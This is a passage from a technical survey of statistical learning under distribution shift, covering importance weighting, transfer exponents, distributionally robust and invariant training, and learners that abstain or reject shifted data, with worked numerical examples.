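In the first row, a weighted sample error of 18.8% gives a bound of 27.8%. The crude inequality with the largest ratio gave 42.6% from the sample. In the second row the bound is 49.5%, about what a coin flip achieves. In the last row, someone who knows the deployment mix can still give group A its weight of 0.4, which accounts for 0.8 points of deployment error. The other 60% of deployment cases could all be right or all be wrong, so the training data place the error only between 0.8% and 60.8%. (For policies that act many times in a row, the corresponding condition is coverage.)

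Cortes and colleagues also show that some dependence on s is unavoidable. If the class contains a rule that is always wrong, then with some fixed positive probability at least one rule's weighted sample error is off by at least √((s − 1)/(4m)). That is 0.8 points in the first row of the table and 3.0 in the second.

With continuous inputs, the weights often have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that still holds in this case if s is finite, but its margin shrinks like m^(−3/8) rather than m^(−1/2), so halving it takes more than six times as many cases instead of four. If the inputs are normally distributed in both training and deployment, s is finite only when the training standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the deployment standard deviation. In a simulation with mixtures of normal distributions, weighting worked when this ratio was 0.75. At 0.3, the learned rule's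 error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases. A training distribution that is too narrow rarely produces the outlying inputs that matter in deployment, and when one does appear, its weight can be far larger than all the others.

A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots in the two-group example increases the effective sample size to about 7,140, but the weighted error (after rescaling the weights to average 1) is 10.1%, well below 18.8%. Users normally choose one power by a statistical criterion or weighted cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) objects that the resulting rule doesn't account for uncertainty about how much to correct.

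### Weights that have to be estimated

Cortes and colleagues assume that the weights are known, but in practice one usually has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* warns that estimating the two densities and dividing them tends to do badly, since estimating a density is itself a hard problem. A classifier can supply the ratio directly. It is trained on a mixture of equal numbers of training and deployment inputs to estimate the probability p that an input came from deployment, and the weight is then p/(1 − p). In the example, six of every seven group B inputs in the mixture come from deployment, which gives the correct weight of 6.

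Errors in the weights cause errors in the estimate. If someone estimates group B's share of deployment at 50% when it is 60%, the weights are 5/9 and 5, and the weighted error is 16%. This estimate has a bias of 2.8 points, which more labelled training cases would not remove. In general, when both the true and the estimated weights average 1, the bias is at most half the mean absolute error of the weights. This bound is 10 points here.

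The weights are easy to estimate with two groups but very hard to estimate with many continuous features. In Jiao and colleagues' bounds, the error from estimating the weights shrinks like m^(−b/(2b+p)), where m now counts unlabelled deployment inputs, p is the number of input dimensions and b measures how smooth the log density ratio is. If b = 2, halving this error takes about 23 times as much data in five dimensions and 2⁵² times as much in 100 dimensions.

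Jiao and colleagues therefore first learn a few features that retain everything relevant to the label, then estimate the weights on those features alone. Using fewer features also reduces the variance even when the weights are known. Suppose that in the two-group example 10% of training patients and 60% of deployment patients filled in a new registration form, and the form has nothing to do with group or disease. Weighting by both group and form squares the mean squared weight, to 14.3, and reduces the effective sample size to about 700. Leaving out the form restores it to 2,650 and loses nothing, as long as the rule ignores the form too. But learned features may lose information about the label. If they do, the chance of a label given the features can differ between training and deployment even under covariate shift, and the bound needs extra terms to cover this.

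*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies density-ratio weights that are neither bounded nor known exactly. It notes that much of the literature requires at least one of these conditions.

### An assumption that unlabelled data cannot test

Covariate shift is an assumption about deployment labels, so unlabelled deployment inputs can't confirm it. If group B's error rose to 50% in deployment because the correct answers had changed, the weighted estimate would still be 18.8%, but the true error would be 30.8%.

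Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show how badly this can go wrong. In their example discussed earlier, the label is 0 only between 0.97 and 0.99, and all deployment inputs are above 0.99. Ordinary training gets every deployment case wrong, while weighting finds a rule that gets them all right. Changing only the deployment labels from 1 to 0 leaves the data the learner receives unchanged, but then ordinary training gets every deployment case right and weighting gets every one wrong.

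Some deployment labels would reveal a change in how inputs are labelled, but only where the training and deployment samples can be compared. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are many more possible inputs than sampled ones, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples. If none does, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. The covariate shift assumption then restricts the possible labels only when combined with another assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar labels.

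### The transfer exponent

Density ratios take no account of the class of rules, and the distance d ignores which rules a learner is likely to end up with. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, propose a measure that avoids both problems. Define the excess error of a rule as its error minus that of the best rule in the class. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent from training to deployment if, for some constant C, every rule h in the class satisfies

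(excess deployment error of h)^ρ ≤ C × (excess training error of h)

The smallest such ρ is the one of interest. Halving the bound on the excess deployment error requires halving the bound on the excess training error when this ρ is 1, and reducing it by a factor of eight when ρ is 3.

In the two-group example with a perfect rule added to the class, every rule's deployment error is at most six times its training error, so ρ = 1 works with C = 6. The distance d can give a much looser bound. Suppose the rules are thresholds, the true threshold is ½, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and deployment inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Then every threshold's deployment error is at most twice its training error, but d is 0.5 however much data one collects.

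Overlap is not essential either. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin, with training inputs on one sphere around the origin and deployment inputs on a larger or smaller one. No input lies on both spheres, so density ratios are useless. But each rule errs equally often on the two spheres, so ρ and C are both 1. Transfer is possible here because, for every rule in the class, behaviour on one sphere determines behaviour on the other.

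The exponent exceeds 1 when training cases become sparse near the correct boundary. Suppose the correct threshold is at 0, and half of the cases in both training and deployment are spread evenly between −1 and 0. The other half lie between 0 and 1, spread evenly in deployment but with density proportional to t² at position t in training. A threshold wrongly placed at 0.1 misclassifies 5% of deployment cases but only 0.05% of training cases. A threshold at t > 0 has a deployment error of t/2 and a training error of t³/2, so ρ = 3. The mean squared weight is infinite here, so the bounds of Cortes and colleagues do not apply, but ordinary training still finds the correct threshold with enough data.

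If the two distributions swap roles, the threshold at 0.1 misclassifies 5% of training cases and 0.05% of deployment cases. The mistake shows up quickly in training and hardly matters in deployment. The exponent in this direction is 1. Any symmetric distance, including d, assigns both directions the same difficulty, even though one kind of data is much more informative about the boundary than the other.

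### How much deployment labels are worth

In the same example, it takes about 20 labelled deployment cases, on average, to get one between 0 and 0.1, where it can rule out the misplaced threshold. It takes about 2,000 training cases to get one in that range. Ruling out a threshold at 0.01 takes about 200 deployment cases or 2 million training cases.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a general version for a class of VC dimension v, with n_T labelled training cases and n_D labelled deployment cases. If the same rule is best in both places, the excess deployment error is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

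min{ (v/n_T)^(1/((2−κ_T)ρ)), (v/n_D)^(1/(2−κ_D)) }

Here κ_T and κ_D lie between 0 and 1 and are larger when the labels are less noisy. The paper also shows that no learner can beat this rate on every such problem when v is at least 9. If training and deployment labels are equally noisy, setting the two terms equal gives the number of deployment labels that are as useful as a given training set. These are the figures for v = 10, without the constants and logarithms.

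| Transfer exponent ρ | Deployment labels that match 10,000 training cases | Deployment labels that match 1,000,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 21,500 |
| 2 | 316 | 3,160 |
| 3 | 100 | 464 |

At ρ = 2, a deployment label is worth about 32 training labels when the alternative is a training set of 10,000, and about 316 when it is a training set of a million. Deployment labels are therefore worth paying more for when the rule has to be more accurate. When training cases cluster near the boundary, ρ can also be below 1, and a training label is then worth more than a deployment label.

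Because the formula takes a minimum, a learner loses nothing, apart from constants and logarithms, by throwing away whichever of the two data sets is less informative. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method does not require knowing ρ or which data set is more informative. Among the rules that do nearly as well as possible on the labelled deployment cases, it picks the one with the lowest training error. They also describe how to buy labels when the two kinds have different prices. The buyer spends equal amounts on both, doubling the budget each round, and stops when the rules that still fit one of the samples well barely differ on deployment inputs. The total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cheaper option. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe these procedures as theoretical.

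If the rule that does best in training isn't the best in deployment, its excess deployment error is added to the training term. In World 2 of the 200-point example, this adds 100 percentage points, so only deployment labels can help.

Deployment labels are also an efficient way to check a rule already chosen. In the two-group example, suppose a hospital keeps 10,000 labelled cases from the training distribution to check the rule. With known weights, the bound of Cortes and colleagues for a single rule has a margin of 4.9 points at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin from 630 labelled deployment cases. If group B were only 1% of the training distribution, about 60 deployment cases would match the margin from the 10,000 weighted cases. The test on deployment cases needs neither the weights nor the covariate-shift assumption.

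### Weighting large networks

Large networks create a different problem for weighted training. A network that classifies every training case correctly has a weighted training error of zero whatever the weights are, so the weights no longer force a choice between mistakes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights still have any effect. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with weights between the two classes that ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Their effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

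A result about linear rules likely explains why the effect of the weights fades. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent keeps increasing the scores it gives to correct answers, and the boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest cases. That boundary depends on the positions of the cases, not their weights. For a case with a large score z in favour of the right answer, the usual loss is about e^(−z), so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as lowering z by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters when the scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

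Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps a network's parameters small, restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Even when the weights are correct, their effect therefore depends on a penalty chosen for other reasons. The experiments weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift, so they are less direct evidence about covariate shift, though the argument about separable data applies to both.

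The fading affects only training. Weighting a trained network's losses on held-out cases still estimates its deployment error, and Breitholtz and Johansson used the weights this way in their importance-weighted bound. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) develops bounds of this type for density ratios estimated by a network.

Weights can also remain useful if one retrains only the last layer, since a linear rule on fixed features may be unable to fit every case. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that the usual weights are wrong even then, because they ignore the variance that weighting adds in a finite sample. Choosing the weights and the last layer together, while accounting for that variance, gave significantly better results in their experiments.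 Jiao and colleagues' combination of learned features and weights had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared on six synthetic and real data sets. This suggests that weighting can still help neural networks when the features are chosen with the label in mind.

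## Guarantees over a stated set of shifts

Importance weighting needs a sample of deployment inputs, and often nobody has one when the learner must pick a rule. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the sample with a set of distributions that deployment might follow. The learner picks the rule h that minimises

max over D in the set of err_D(h)

If the deployment distribution is in the set, the deployment error can't exceed the maximum error over the set. The strength of the guarantee depends on which distributions the set contains.

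### A cap on the density ratio

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies sets of reweighted training distributions. In the simplest such set, no case becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was in training, so the deployment population is a part of the training population that makes up at least a share α of it. The maximum expected loss over the set is the average loss over the α share of training cases with the highest losses.

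In the two-group example, a cap of 6 makes α one-sixth. The rule's mistakes are 4.8% of training cases and all fall in the worst sixth, so the worst error is 4.8% divided by one-sixth, or 28.8%. This is the density-ratio bound from the first section. The worst-case distribution makes every misclassified patient six times as common, in both groups. This can change the chance of a label given the input, so the guarantee holds without assuming covariate shift.

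The cap may not change which rule the learner picks. With the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error is 6 times the training error (up to 100%), so the rule with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error. Between the original rule and the one that makes no errors on group A but errs on 40% of group B, the robust learner picks the second, because its worst-case error is 24% rather than 28.8%. But its deployment error is also 24%, compared with 18.8% for the original rule. The robust objective differs from ordinary training only when the loss is graded, like the losses used to train neural networks. It then counts only the hardest cases, those with losses above some threshold.

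Other sets limit an average over the weights instead of the largest weight. For example, one can require that ½ × the mean of (w − 1)² stay below some radius, where w is the density ratio. The 40–60 mix has a mean squared weight of 3.78, so the radius must be at least 1.39 for the set to contain it. With e for the training error, the worst error over this set is

e + √( 2 × radius × e(1 − e) ) = 40.4%

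Both sets contain the true deployment distribution, but the second also allows ratios above 6 on the cases that the rule gets wrong.

Duchi and Namkoong prove how much data it takes to estimate such maxima. Their sets limit, roughly, the mean of w^k for some k > 1, and a smaller k gives a larger set. For k of 2 or more, the margin shrinks like 1/√m, up to logarithms, as in ordinary learning. For k between 1 and 2, it shrinks like m^(−(k−1)/k), so halving the margin takes about 8 times as much data at k = 1.5 and 32 times as much at k = 1.25. They also prove that no method has a better rate on every problem. Estimation is hard because the worst distribution can put a lot of weight on losses so rare that the training sample doesn't contain them.

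The theorem's constants are large. For k = 2, the radius above and 10,000 cases, the margin for a single rule is about 400 percentage points, and a margin of 10 points would take about 27 million cases. The theorem also doesn't cover the capped ratio, which is the limit as k goes to infinity. For the 0–1 loss, one can handle that case without the theorem by multiplying the PAC bound by 6, which gives the 42.6% from the first section. This also multiplies the sampling margin by 6, so restoring the original margin takes 36 times as many cases.

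### Small movements of the inputs

Capping the ratio does not protect against inputs that the training distribution never produces, such as the slightly brighter images from a new MRI scanner. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a set that covers such inputs. A function c(z, z₀), typically the squared distance, measures the size of a change from z₀ to z in a single case. The transport distance (or Wasserstein distance) between two distributions is the lowest average c needed to turn one into the other, and the set contains every distribution within a distance r of the training distribution. If c is infinite whenever the label changes, only the inputs can move.

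Suppose every correctly classified case lies at least 2 units from the boundary of the rule. Moving one across costs at least 4, so with a budget of r = 0.2 at most 5% of cases can cross, and the error rises by at most 5 points. For general losses, Sinha and colleagues use the identity

worst expected loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γr + average over z₀ of max over z [ ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) ] }

The inner maximum moves each training case to the point where its loss, minus a penalty of γ per unit of cost, is largest. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the quantity in braces, calculated from the sample, plus a margin is an upper bound on the true worst case for every rule, budget and penalty at once. The margin grows like √(p/m) for a rule with p parameters and m training cases. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, it is already about 4 before the constants are included,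 which makes the bound useless for a loss between 0 and 1. They concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave the margin out when they plot their certificates.

The calculation also requires a smooth loss and a large penalty on shifting the data, which limits it to small shifts. Otherwise the inner maximum is hard to find, and for networks with ReLU units it is NP-hard. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way kept at least 99% accuracy on the ordinary test set. It matched or outperformed other methods against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

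Transport sets are a poor fit for a change in the mix of groups. If the typical distance between a patient in A and one in B is L, turning the 90–10 mix into the 40–60 mix means moving half of the patients that far, a mean squared displacement of about 0.5·L². A transport set large enough to include this shift also allows every correctly classified patient to move by 0.7·L. If that is enough to cross the decision boundary, the worst-case error is 100%.

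### Mixtures of known groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, argue that broad sets make learners guard against implausible distributions. Their set contains only mixtures of the groups labelled in the training data. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' errors, so the highest error on any mixture is the error on the worst group. In the two-group example, this maximum is 30% for the original rule, whatever the deployment mix, so a robust learner selects that rule over the one that errs on 40% of group B.

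Here the amount of data needed depends on the smallest group. For 1,000 rules tested on 9,000 cases from A and 1,000 from B, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound put each rule's sample error within 2.5 percentage points of its true error on A and within 7.5 points on B, with 95% confidence that all these bounds hold together. The table compares the sets of shifts, assuming that sample errors equal true errors.

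| What one knows about deployment | Worst error | Bound from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| No density ratio exceeds 6 | 28.8% | 42.6% |
| Half the mean of (w − 1)² is at most 1.39 | 40.4% | 49.9% |
| It is some mixture of A and B | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| It is 40% A and 60% B | 18.8% | 24.3% |

The third row covers a deployment population that is entirely group B, where the density ratio is 10. A cap of 10 on that ratio would give a worst error of 48%. The mixture set gives a lower worst error because it excludes any change within a group.

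Sagawa and colleagues tested group-robust training on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most training cases. The first is telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs that usually show waterbirds over water. The second is recognising blond hair in a collection with few blond men. The third is judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" usually go with a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new cases from the worst group.

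| Task | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group-robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, the robust objective made almost no difference on two of the tasks. As with importance weights, the objective stops mattering once a network fits every training case. If training stops earlier, the network still makes some mistakes, and the objective determines which cases it gets wrong. A strong penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well as early stopping on the two image tasks. Average accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points compared with ordinary training stopped early.

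These are accuracies measured on test data, not guarantees from the training sample. With 56 cases in the smallest group, Hoeffding's inequality would leave a margin of error of 18 percentage points even for a single rule chosen in advance.

### Choosing the set

All three methods require someone to choose the set of shifts, but the training data don't show how far deployment will stray. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice an important open question. They suggest splitting the training data into groups that differ, for example by the size of the quantity to be predicted, and picking the set whose rule does best on the worst held-out group. They also suggest tuning on a small sample from a harder-than-average population, if one is available. Both are sensible ways to use observed variation, but Duchi and Namkoong are clear that the formal guarantee covers only the shifts in the chosen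 set.

One can also set the largest acceptable error first, then calculate how large a shift would produce it. If a hospital can tolerate an error of 20% in the two-group example, the guarantee holds for any density ratio up to 4.2, or any mixture with up to 64% of patients from group B. The hospital still has to judge whether a larger shift is likely, but doctors may find that easier than choosing a radius.

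Deployment may also lie outside the set. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) extends a bound for several training environments that adds four quantities: a weighted average of the errors in the training environments, the same weighted average of their joint errors with deployment, the distance from deployment to the nearest mixture, and the largest distance between two training environments. Both distances are measured by d, as in the earlier bounds. The bound again includes the unknown λ, and the largest distance between training environments can make it vacuous even if deployment is a mixture. In the two-group example, that distance is 1 whenever the class can single out group B.

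### Variables that nobody recorded

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) defines the set of shifts by how much unmeasured variables could matter. A language model loses some information when it turns text into numbers, and other relevant facts, such as who wrote the text, may not be in the text at all. The covariate shift assumption can therefore hold given everything relevant but fail given only the numbers. Reweighting then gives the wrong answer however much data there is.

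Lin and colleagues start from an estimate that combines density-ratio weights with a model that predicts the loss on each case. The omitted variables can throw this estimate off by at most

R · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data can be used to estimate σ, the root mean squared error of the loss predictor, and ν, the root mean squared weight, but not the other three quantities. C_Y² is the share of the predictor's squared error that the omitted variables would remove, C_D² is the proportion by which they would raise the mean squared weight, and R is the correlation between their corrections to the predictor and to the weights.

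Suppose the hospital in the two-group example never recorded the group, and nothing else in its records distinguishes the patients. Every weight is then 1, and the predicted loss for each patient and the estimated deployment error are both 4.8%. Here σ is 0.214 and ν is 1. Someone who knew the groups could calculate that C_Y is 0.39, C_D is 1.67 and R is 1, which gives a correction of 14 percentage points and a bound of 18.8%, equal to the true error. A hospital that guessed half the true value for the product of the three would get a bound of 11.8%, which is below the true error. One that assumed the omitted variables predict every mistake would set C_Y to 1 and get 40.4%, the same as the worst case over the set that limits the mean of (w − 1)².

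In their main test, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems that it had probably seen in training, and on altered versions that it probably hadn't. The usual estimate was too optimistic about the altered problems, and more so when the alteration changed the reasoning than when it changed only surface details such as the numbers. Raising the three unknown values eventually made the bound match the measured performance. But finding out how far to raise them required the answers to the altered problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the values could have been chosen beforehand.

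Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some recorded variables, measuring how much they matter, and using the result as a benchmark for the unrecorded ones. This is better than a guess, though the unrecorded variables may matter more. There is also no safe default for the product of R, C_Y and C_D. When they trained models to minimise the bound, performance in deployment was best with a product of about 0.8 on a task of scoring emotion in sentences, and about 0.06 on detecting hate speech. Performance eventually declined above those values, so too much caution can also make a model perform worse.

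### Relations that survive the change

The sets so far limit the size of a shift. Invariance methods allow shifts of any size, as long as one causal relation stays intact. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with a quantity Y to predict, a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

- X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance s.
- Y is X₁ plus independent noise of variance s.
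- X₂ is Y plus independent noise of variance 1.

The training data come from two environments, with s = 10 and s = 20. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data predicts Y by 0.06·X₁ + 0.94·X₂, because the effect X₂ predicts Y much more precisely than the cause X₁ does. The pooled rule's mean squared error is about 0.94, whereas the causal rule, which predicts Y by X₁ alone, has errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments. If something in deployment sets X₂ to a million, the pooled rule's squared error is about 9 × 10¹¹, while the causal rule's error is unchanged.

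Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016 to find such causes. For each subset of the variables, the method fits one regression and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. It then keeps only the variables shared by all the subsets that pass. If the mechanism behind Y is the same in every environment, the set of Y's direct causes passes a 95% test with 95% probability, and when it passes, every variable the method keeps is a direct cause. The method may miss some direct causes, and Arjovsky and colleagues found it conservative in their simulations. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable. In the example above, the method doesn't find X₁, because the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment.

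Invariant risk minimisation drops the search over subsets. It looks for features Φ of the input such that one final classifier w, applied to those features, is the best possible in every training environment at once. Among the features that qualify, it picks those with the lowest total error. Since this is hard to compute, Arjovsky and colleagues minimise a substitute,

sum over environments of { err_e(Φ) + penalty × ( derivative of err_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1 )² }

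where err_e is the expected loss in environment e and Φ now outputs the prediction itself. If the derivative is zero, then multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error to first order.

For a linear rule aX₁ + bX₂ in the example, the derivative is zero when

b² + s·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) = 0

This must hold for both s = 10 and s = 20, so both terms must be zero. Then b = 0, and a is 0 or 1. The error term rules out a = 0, which leaves the causal rule.

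Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for linear rules. If the training environments are varied enough, a rule that is invariant across them is also invariant across all environments that preserve the relation. The theorem requires more than q − r + q/r environments, where q is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the feature map, so 100 inputs and rank 10 require more than 100 environments. The theorem also assumes that the expectations in each environment are known exactly, so it doesn't cover sampling error. They tried to prove a nonlinear version but could not.

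Their best-known experiment uses coloured digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in deployment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Deployment accuracy |
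|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Robust training over mixtures of the two environments would not have helped, because a rule based on colour errs on at most 20% of cases in any such mixture, while a rule based on shape errs on 25%. But if the data are divided into four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, the deployment distribution is also a mixture of the groups. The colour rule is then wrong on every case in its worst group, while the shape rule is wrong on about 25% of cases in each group. Group-robust training can solve the problem, provided that someone already suspects colour. Invariant risk minimisation, however, requires only a record of which environment each image came from.

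### Where invariance breaks down

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the linear guarantee fails when there are too few environments for the number of misleading features. A rule that uses only those features can then satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the causal rule. For nonlinear rules, they showed that a rule can be almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinary one in a sufficiently different deployment environment. In the coloured digits example, a rule that classifies red and green digits by shape but calls every blue digit a 7 does as well as the shape rule in all the training environments, because they contain no blue digits.

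In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found a problem with the substitute objective itself. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. If the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is squared, and shape is wrong in 10% of cases instead of 25%, the best rule based on shape alone outputs ±0.8 and has an error of 0.36 in every environment. Another rule has a sign that follows the shape, but its size is 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29 when they don't. Its penalty is zero in every environment, however many there are, and its errors in the two training environments are 0.24 and 0.30. The substitute objective is therefore lower for this rule than for the shape rule. In deployment its error is 0.76, not much better than the 0.85 of ordinary training.

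The full objective would exclude this rule, because the chance of each label given the rule's output differs between environments. The substitute penalises a rule only if rescaling all its outputs by the same factor would lower the loss. At the 25% label noise used in the original experiment, no rule of this form that uses colour has zero penalty, so that experiment could not have revealed the problem.

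*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared invariant risk minimisation, which both researchers had helped invent, with other methods. It used seven collections of images, each from several environments, and tuned all the methods in the same way. No method, including invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training, clearly outperformed carefully tuned ordinary training. This is strong evidence against using these methods by default on image benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about shifts that reverse a shortcut, because on many image benchmarks the models with the best ordinary accuracy also do best after the shift, so invariance has little to correct.

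### Low regret requires a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, one can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone. A policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls below that of the best policy for the same conditions. The approximation becomes exact as the regret goes to zero.

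A one-variable case shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a patient has a disease and earns 1 if it is right. The agent is told that, with probability q, something will prevent the disease, and that otherwise nothing changes. If p is the usual chance of disease, an optimal agent bets on disease as long as (1 − q)·p is above ½. If it switches to betting against disease at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. If its regret is only known to be at most 0.05, the same switch means p is between 0.76 and 0.84. Repeating this with other variables fixed, such as whether the patient smokes, shows which of them affect the disease and by how much.

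The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent's action must not affect the variables that determine its reward, so the theorem covers betting on the disease but not treating it. The best action must depend on the distribution, since otherwise the agent's choices would reveal nothing. The set of shifts must include interventions on each relevant variable and random mixtures of them, and the agent must know which shift it faces. Even then, the result holds for almost all environments, not all.

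The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, or that an agent's causal model can be found by inspecting its parameters. It doesn't apply to every rule that is robust in the sense of the earlier methods, either. In the coloured-digit task, the best shape rule is right 75% of the time in every environment, without any information about how colour relates to the label. But where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, an agent that knew this could predict the opposite label and be right 90% of the time, so the shape rule has a regret of 15 points there.

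## Rules that test the deployment data or abstain

In the two-point example from the impossibility theorems, all training cases lie at 0.2 and all deployment cases at 0.8, so the learner can only guess the deployment label. But a learner with unlabelled deployment inputs could detect the gap and abstain, either on individual cases or by returning no rule at all for the deployment sample.

### Abstaining on single cases

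Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, where P stands for the training distribution and Q for the deployment distribution. The learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment inputs. It returns a rule h and a set of inputs on which h answers, and it has to keep two rates low:

- the rejection rate, which is the probability that the rule abstains on a *training* case
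- the selective error, which is the probability that the rule answers a *deployment* case and gets it wrong

The learner succeeds if the two rates add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every pair of distributions where one rule in the class is right on every training and deployment case, so that λ is 0.

Rejections are counted on training cases because no learner can promise to answer most deployment cases, since in the two-point example it should answer none. A low rejection rate in training still limits abstention in deployment, by the two crude inequalities from the first section with abstentions in place of mistakes. In the two-group example, a rule that abstains on all of group B rejects 10% of training cases and 60% of deployment cases. Both inequalities give a limit of exactly 60% (10% + 50% and 6 × 10%).

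Abstaining on group B would cut the errors from 18.8% of deployment cases to 0.8%, but the rule would be useless to most of the hospital's patients. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such situations, because uneven rejections can do harm, and they recommend collecting more diverse training data instead. The selective error is a share of all deployment cases, so if a rule answers only one case in ten, a selective error of 5% means that up to half of its answers can be wrong.

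Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Pick a rule h that makes no mistakes on the labelled training cases.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on every training case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, not counting those already rejected.
3. Abstain wherever h and c disagree, and go back to step 2. Stop when no such c exists.

Every round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The correct rule is itself a candidate for c because it agrees with h on every training case, so the search would have continued if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs. Rejectron never rejects an input from the training sample, and a VC argument extends this to most new cases from the training distribution.

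Rosenfeld and Garg find their critic through a similar search for disagreement, but they must assume that h does no worse against the correct labels than against the critic's. Rejectron instead assumes that the class contains a perfect rule, and its guarantee weakens quickly when labels are noisy. If the best rule errs on a share η of cases in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee fewer errors and rejections than a constant times √η, and √η is 10% when η is 1%.

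For a class of VC dimension v, with m labelled training cases and m unlabelled deployment inputs, the rejection rate is at most ε* and the selective error at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √( 8v·ln(2m)/m ) + 8·ln(16/δ)/m

To limit the selective error of a threshold to 5% with 95% confidence, this formula requires about 167,000 cases of each kind. The bound of Blumer and colleagues required 1,284 without a shift. Part of the difference is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than a constant times √(v/m), whereas the error shrinks like v/m without a shift.

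A version of the theorem covers an adversary who studies h and then picks the deployment inputs. A spammer might find one image that h gets wrong and send it thousands of times. A set of accepted inputs chosen in advance would offer no protection, but Rejectron chooses the set after seeing the inputs and can reject every copy.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole sample

Rejectron needs a method for finding the rule in the class with the fewest errors on any given data, which is NP-hard for some very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for a goal that a fast algorithm can reach. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the learner either rejects the deployment sample or accepts it and outputs a rule h. It must satisfy two conditions:

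- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then err_D(h) ≤ ε.
- **Completeness.** If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness has to hold for every deployment distribution, but the fast algorithms require training inputs from a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Completeness is a weak condition because it lets the learner reject after any shift, even a harmless one. The learner could reject the 40–60 mix in the two-group example even if its rule were perfect on both groups.

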